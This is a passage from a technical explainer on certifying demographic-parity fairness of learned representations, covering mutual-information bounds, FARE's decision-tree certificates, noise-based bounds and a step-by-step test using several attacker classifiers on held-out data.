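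Luo and colleagues also tried replacing the attacker with a bound on mutual information. Using Gupta and colleagues' inequality, they calculated that the parity gap on Adult would be guaranteed to be at most 0.2 if $U$ leaked no more than 0.0044 nats. This limit is stricter than necessary, because Pinsker's inequality gives the same guarantee at $2\pi(1-\pi)\varepsilon^2 \approx 0.018$ nats.

But they couldn't compute $I(U;Z)$ either, so they limited a larger quantity that includes everything $U$ reveals about $X$. Keeping that quantity below 0.0044 nats, or even 0.018, leaves almost no information in $U$ for any task. The measured gap stayed close to zero, far below the limit of 0.2, and the representation predicted income poorly.

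### FARE: a short list of possible representations

*FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2022) avoids the need for an optimal attacker by restricting the encoder. The encoder is a decision tree that gives everyone who reaches the same leaf the same vector. If the tree has $k$ leaves, $U$ has at most $k$ possible values, called cells. The best attacker only has to know which group is overrepresented in each cell, and we can estimate that by counting.

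Here is an example with three cells and two groups of equal size. The last column is an upper confidence limit from a sample of 10,000 people:

| Cell | Share of people | Group 1's share of cell | Best guess is right | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% | 50% | 51.8% |
| B | 30% | 60% | 60% | 62.2% |
| C | 20% | 35% | 65% | 67.6% |

The best attacker is right 56% of the time, so for groups of equal size the gap is 2 × 0.56 − 1 = 0.12. Using the upper limits instead of the observed shares raises it to 0.16. Allowing for error in the estimated cell sizes, with another 10,000 people, brings the certificate to about 0.17. When the groups differ in size, FARE weights them equally and also allows for error in their estimated sizes.

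With 95% confidence, this certificate holds for every classifier built on $U$. It assumes only that the data were sampled independently, and it requires no attacker. But the number of cells has to stay small. If 10,000 people were spread evenly over 100 cells and every cell were exactly half group 1, the certificate would still be above 0.3.

On health records with age as $Z$, one of FARE's representations had a measured gap of 0.262 and a certificate of 0.391. Jovanović and colleagues then trained 24 other classifiers on that representation, half of them to be as unfair as possible. Some had larger gaps than the original classifier, but all stayed below 0.391.

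Merging people into cells discards information. FARE's best accuracy was up to 1.5 percentage points below that of a classifier trained on the original data. The loss was larger on five new health tasks. With measured gaps of at most 0.20, FARE's accuracy was 0.5 to 5.6 points lower than that of the best uncertified method. Its certificates there were between 0.48 and 0.73, which would be too weak for most purposes. Stricter settings brought the certificate down to 0.12 on three of the tasks but lowered accuracy by about another 4 to 5 points.

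Luo and colleagues report that FARE's certificates were often several times larger than the limit the user wanted, and that FRG usually predicted better at small limits. FRG has an advantage in this comparison because its bound assumes an optimal attacker and FARE's doesn't.

### Adding noise before release

Adding noise to the encoder is another way to restrict $U$. *Learning Smooth and Fair Representations* (2020) proves that if the noise keeps a certain measure of information about $X$ finite, the average error of an estimated certificate shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. Jovanović and colleagues object that a bound on the average error gives no guarantee for the particular sample a developer has.

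Hore and Barber give a bound that applies to a particular sample. The developer adds random noise of a fixed size to every vector, and the bound limits the gap of any classifier that receives the noisy vectors. With 5,000 people in each group and 95% confidence, the bound is the estimated distance plus about 0.024. The developer must release only the noisy vectors, since the bound doesn't cover the originals.

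This works best in few dimensions. When the data spread over many more dimensions than the logarithm of the sample size (8.5 for 5,000 people), a little noise leaves the bound close to 1 even for identical groups. A representation of 300 numbers would therefore need a lot of noise, unless its vectors lie close to a low-dimensional subspace.

### A test for an adversarially trained representation

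These results support the following procedure:

1. Freeze the encoder and any scrubber. Take people whose data played no part in training them, and divide these people into an attack set and a held-out set.
2. Train several kinds of attacker on the attack set, including an SVM and a nearest-neighbour classifier as well as neural networks. Make each one guess group 1 when its probability is above that group's overall share.
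3. Run every attacker on the held-out set and compute an upper bound on each one's parity gap. Use Hoeffding's inequality if there are enough people, because it doesn't break down when an attacker gives everyone the same answer. If independence within each task label is the goal, do this separately for each label and divide $\delta$ between them.
4. Keep the largest bound. This needs no correction for the number of attackers, because it can be too low only if the bound for the attacker with the largest true gap is too low.
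5. If the largest bound is above the limit, don't release the representation. Test any retrained version on new held-out people.
6. If it is below the limit, report which attackers the test included. A result of 0.068 means that, with 95% confidence, none of those attackers has a larger gap. It doesn't cover other classifiers.

A guarantee that covers every classifier requires a further change to the representation. The developer could add noise, or replace each vector with the nearest of a few fixed vectors and apply FARE's calculation to the resulting cells. Jovanović and colleagues tried a version of the second method with clusters of the original data, and both the measured gaps and the certificates were much worse than with their trees. Clusters of vectors from an adversarially trained encoder might do better, because the encoder has already removed some of the information about $Z$,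 but they didn't test this.
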